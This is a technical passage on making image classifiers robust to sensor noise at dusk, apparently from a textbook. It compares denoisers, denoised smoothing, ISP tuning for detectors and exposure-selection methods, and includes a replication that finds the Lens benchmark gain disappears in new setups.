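Putting a denoiser in front of the classifier leaves the classifier unchanged, which suits a team that bought its model from someone else. But the denoiser can leave blotches, remove real detail and add false detail. A classifier trained on clean pictures has not seen images like these, so the denoiser replaces one distribution shift with another.

A simple denoiser that averages each pixel with its eight neighbours weakens fine detail along with the noise. Suppose a distant letter has a stroke one pixel wide that differs from the surrounding paint by 0.8 in brightness, and the noise has σ = 0.2. Averaging cuts the noise to 0.067, but it also cuts the stroke's contrast by the same factor, to 0.27, because only three of the nine pixels lie on the stroke. The picture looks cleaner, but the ratio of contrast to noise is still 4, so the stroke is no easier to detect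 at each pixel. Better denoisers follow edges and lose less contrast, but they have to estimate where the edges are.

Ford and colleagues tested several published methods of cleaning a picture before classification, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of brightness levels and a learned denoiser. None improved accuracy on pictures with Gaussian noise. These methods were designed to stop adversarial examples, so the result is only weak evidence about how a denoiser built for a particular camera would perform. It does show that removing small variations from a picture is not enough by itself to improve accuracy in noise.

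The shift largely disappears if the team also trains the classifier on denoised pictures, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier. That requires retraining, and a team that can retrain could instead train on noisy pictures directly, so it would have to compare the two approaches.

**Denoised smoothing** is a version that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, denoises them, classifies them and takes a vote. If a fraction p of all possible noisy copies would get the label "stop", with p above one half, then no change to the original picture shorter than

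R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Length here means the same as the distance between two pictures did earlier. The guarantee follows from the same geometry as the earlier bound on distances to errors: a change of length r can lower p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) at worst, which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. It holds for any denoiser, because it depends only on the votes. A denoiser that confuses the classifier lowers p and so shrinks R, or produces a guarantee for the wrong label.

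With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58, which is large enough to cover many adversarial examples but not the camera's noise. In a picture with 150,528 values, noise of only σ = 0.05 has a typical length of 19.4, more than 30 times R. The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. The software has to estimate p from a sample of copies, and to be 99.9 percent confident that p is at least 0.99, it needs about 690 copies that all get the same label. At 30 frames a second, the classifier would have to run more than 20,000 times a second.

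The method might still help with noise at dusk, though without a guarantee. Adding noise of 0.25 to a picture that already has independent noise of 0.05 gives a total of √(0.25² + 0.05²), or 0.255, so the denoiser receives almost the same noise level at dusk as by day. In late dusk, when the picture already has noise of 0.22, the total is 0.33, which is much further from the daytime level. The added noise also obscures detail in every daytime picture.

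### Processing the picture for the network

Engineers can tune the ISP for the network instead of correcting images from an ISP tuned for people. *AdaptiveISP* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this for YOLOv3, an object detector whose parameters are left unchanged. A separate small network takes the image and selects one processing step, such as sharpening or white balance, along with its settings. It then uses the processed image to select the next step. The small network is trained by reinforcement learning, and the reward for each step is the reduction in the detector's error minus a penalty for slow steps. Each selection takes 1.2 milliseconds on a modest graphics card.

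On real low-light pictures, YOLOv3's mean average precision rose from 55.6 with the camera's ordinary output to 71.4 with an ISP tuned for detection and adapted to each picture. Two detectors not used in the training also improved, from 57.0 to 69.7 and from 50.3 to 74.0. A fixed sequence of steps with tuned settings reached 70.1, so most of the gain came from tuning the ISP for detection rather than adapting it to each picture.

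The system's choices differ from a photographer's. For noisy pictures taken at high gain, it usually removed the colour first, presumably because much of the noise was in the colour. That might be a bad idea for road signs, where colour carries meaning. The system never chose its denoising step, even when Wang and colleagues removed the penalty for slowness, but it used the step that sharpens or blurs on every picture. A little blur may have removed enough of the noise. The result applies to one denoiser and one set of pictures, but it agrees with the earlier finding that denoising made almost no difference to networks trained on the kind of picture they received.

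Another option is to give the detector raw data and let it learn its own processing. RAWild, by Liu and colleagues, computes the distribution of brightness values in a raw image, and a small network uses it to predict a tone curve for the whole image and a colour correction that varies across it. The table gives the mean average precision of two detectors, one built on ResNet-50 and one on the newer Swin Transformer, after training with each kind of input. LOD is the low-light set that Wang and colleagues used, and ROD comes from a Sony sensor with a very wide brightness range.

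| Input | LOD, ResNet-50 | LOD, Swin | ROD, ResNet-50 | ROD, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data, unprocessed | 57.1 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 32.5 |
| Ordinary ISP | 58.8 | 69.8 | 41.8 | 48.9 |
| AdaptiveISP | 61.4 | 59.9 | 43.8 | 44.4 |
| RAWild | 69.1 | 69.9 | 55.4 | 51.9 |

Unprocessed raw data did worst in every column. With the Swin detector, AdaptiveISP scored 9.9 points lower than the ordinary ISP on LOD and 4.5 points lower on ROD. RAWild's lead over the ordinary ISP on LOD shrank from 10.3 points with ResNet-50 to 0.1 with Swin. These detectors had been trained on the kind of images they received, unlike those in the AdaptiveISP study. A machine-oriented ISP is therefore probably most useful when the network can't be retrained, since a network that can be retrained may learn to work with an ordinary ISP.

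RAWild also trained one detector on several sensors. On a collection with four bit depths, the detector scored 35.3, compared with 26.0 for the next best method. All the test sensors were also in the training set, so this result doesn't show how the detector would do with a camera it wasn't trained on. Liu and colleagues simulate further cameras by varying colour response, exposure, lighting and bit depth, but they change exposure by multiplying the pixel values. As with other artificially darkened pictures, this leaves out the extra shot noise of a real dark scene, which is the main problem for the stop sign.

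### Choosing the exposure for the network

No processing can recover light that the sensor didn't collect, so some researchers adjust the exposure instead. Lens, which Baek and colleagues introduced in 2025, photographs a scene at several settings, runs the classifier on each picture and keeps the picture with the highest softmax confidence. It needs no training or labels. The full version tries 27 combinations of gain, shutter speed and aperture.

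In the original results, average accuracy across 12 models on ImageNet-ES rose from 59.8 percent with auto exposure to 85.6 percent with Lens. On Diverse, it rose from 34.2 to 59.8 percent. Some of the pictures Lens chose were so dark or bright that people would struggle to make out the details.

On ImageNet-ES, choosing one of the 27 settings at random gave 65.6 percent, better than auto exposure. A working auto-exposure system should easily beat random choice, so the one tested may have been badly suited to a bright screen in a dark room. If so, part of the gain from Lens came from comparing it with a weak baseline.

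Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, tested this more directly. They randomly picked 20 of the 1,000 pictures in Diverse, printed them again and photographed them with a different camera at five light levels. They used the same 27 settings as the original but varied the print size and the zoom. The first new setup was their best reconstruction of the original one. The table gives the average accuracy of 12 models, in percent. The last two columns show the accuracy possible when the correct labels are used to choose either one setting for all pictures or the best setting for each picture and model.

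| Setup | Auto exposure | Lens | Best single setting | Best setting each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark, same 20 pictures | 28.4 | 49.0 | 51.5 | 74.6 |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9 | 52.3 | 55.2 | 79.2 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 81.3 |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3 | 85.1 | 86.7 | 94.7 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6 | 87.0 | 87.3 | 95.8 |

The advantage of more than 20 points disappeared in all four new setups. Auto exposure led by 0.6 to 1.6 points, a difference that means little with 20 pictures. The setups also share those pictures, so they are not independent tests. It is fair to conclude that Lens was no better on average, though it still helped some models. EfficientNet-B0, the smallest of the 12, did better with Lens in all four setups.

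Yuan and colleagues don't know what made the original benchmark so hard for auto exposure. The benchmark's auto-exposure pictures are darker and blurrier than their own. The camera may have measured the light over the whole frame, including a white page around the print, and so underexposed the print. Differences in printing, lighting and camera could also have contributed. The original uncropped photographs, which might show the cause, are not public.

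They also photographed four real objects (a model dog, two model cars and a model frog) in three kinds of light. Auto exposure scored 62.5 percent and Lens 51.4. The difference is in the same direction as with the prints, but the evidence is weak because there were only 12 combinations of object and light, so a single answer changes a model's score by 8.3 points.

Choosing the best exposure each time would still have gained 8 to 25 points over auto exposure in the new setups, which suggests that better exposure control is worth pursuing. But a real system would probably gain less, because this figure counts a picture as correct if any of the 27 exposures gives the right answer, even by luck. If a model had an independent 5 percent chance of being right at each setting, it would be right at least once 75 percent of the time. Real errors are not independent, so luck plays a smaller part, but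 without the label, a camera has no way to distinguish a lucky exposure from a good one.

Lens also depends on the classifier's confidence, which noise can raise for a wrong answer. Im and colleagues instead select exposures for which the statistics inside the network are closest to those for ordinary ImageNet pictures, then take a vote among the predictions from several exposures. Their method reached 87.9 percent on ImageNet-ES and 67.3 percent on Diverse, 2 to 3 points above the best combination of Lens with another method. Its lead of more than 25 points over auto exposure was measured on the same two benchmarks and may shrink in the same way.

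Speed is also an obstacle in a car. All 27 pictures take 2.41 seconds to capture, during which a car at 54 km/h travels 36 metres. A version limited to fast shutter speeds takes 0.16 seconds, or 2.4 metres. With ResNet-18, it kept almost all the gain on ImageNet-ES but scored only 25.1 percent on Diverse, compared with 34.6 for the full version. The slowest shutter setting, a quarter of a second, would smear the nearby stop sign from the earlier example by 56 pixels, three quarters of its width. Im and colleagues suggest using their own method for static scenes, such as inspection and fixed security cameras, where exposure control of this kind is much more practical.

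### Which repair to try first

The best starting point depends on what the team knows and what it can change. In the table, "fixed" means the team can't change that part.

| Situation | Repair to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Known camera, model can change | Retrain on the camera's own dusk frames, or on calibrated noise passed through its ISP, and keep about half the pictures clean | Accuracy in fog and at low contrast |
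| Unknown camera, model can change | Retrain with moderate noise and varied pictures from many cameras | Accuracy on a camera and a noise type left out of the training |
| Fixed model, camera can change | Tune the ISP for the model, then the exposure | Whether the gain over a well-set auto exposure holds in several setups |
| Fixed camera, no labelled frames from it | Compute new normalisation statistics in advance from many unlabelled dusk frames | Accuracy on clean pictures and in changing light |
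| Fixed model and fixed camera | Try a denoiser between them, and reject frames that remain too noisy | Whether the denoiser lowers accuracy on clean or distant signs |
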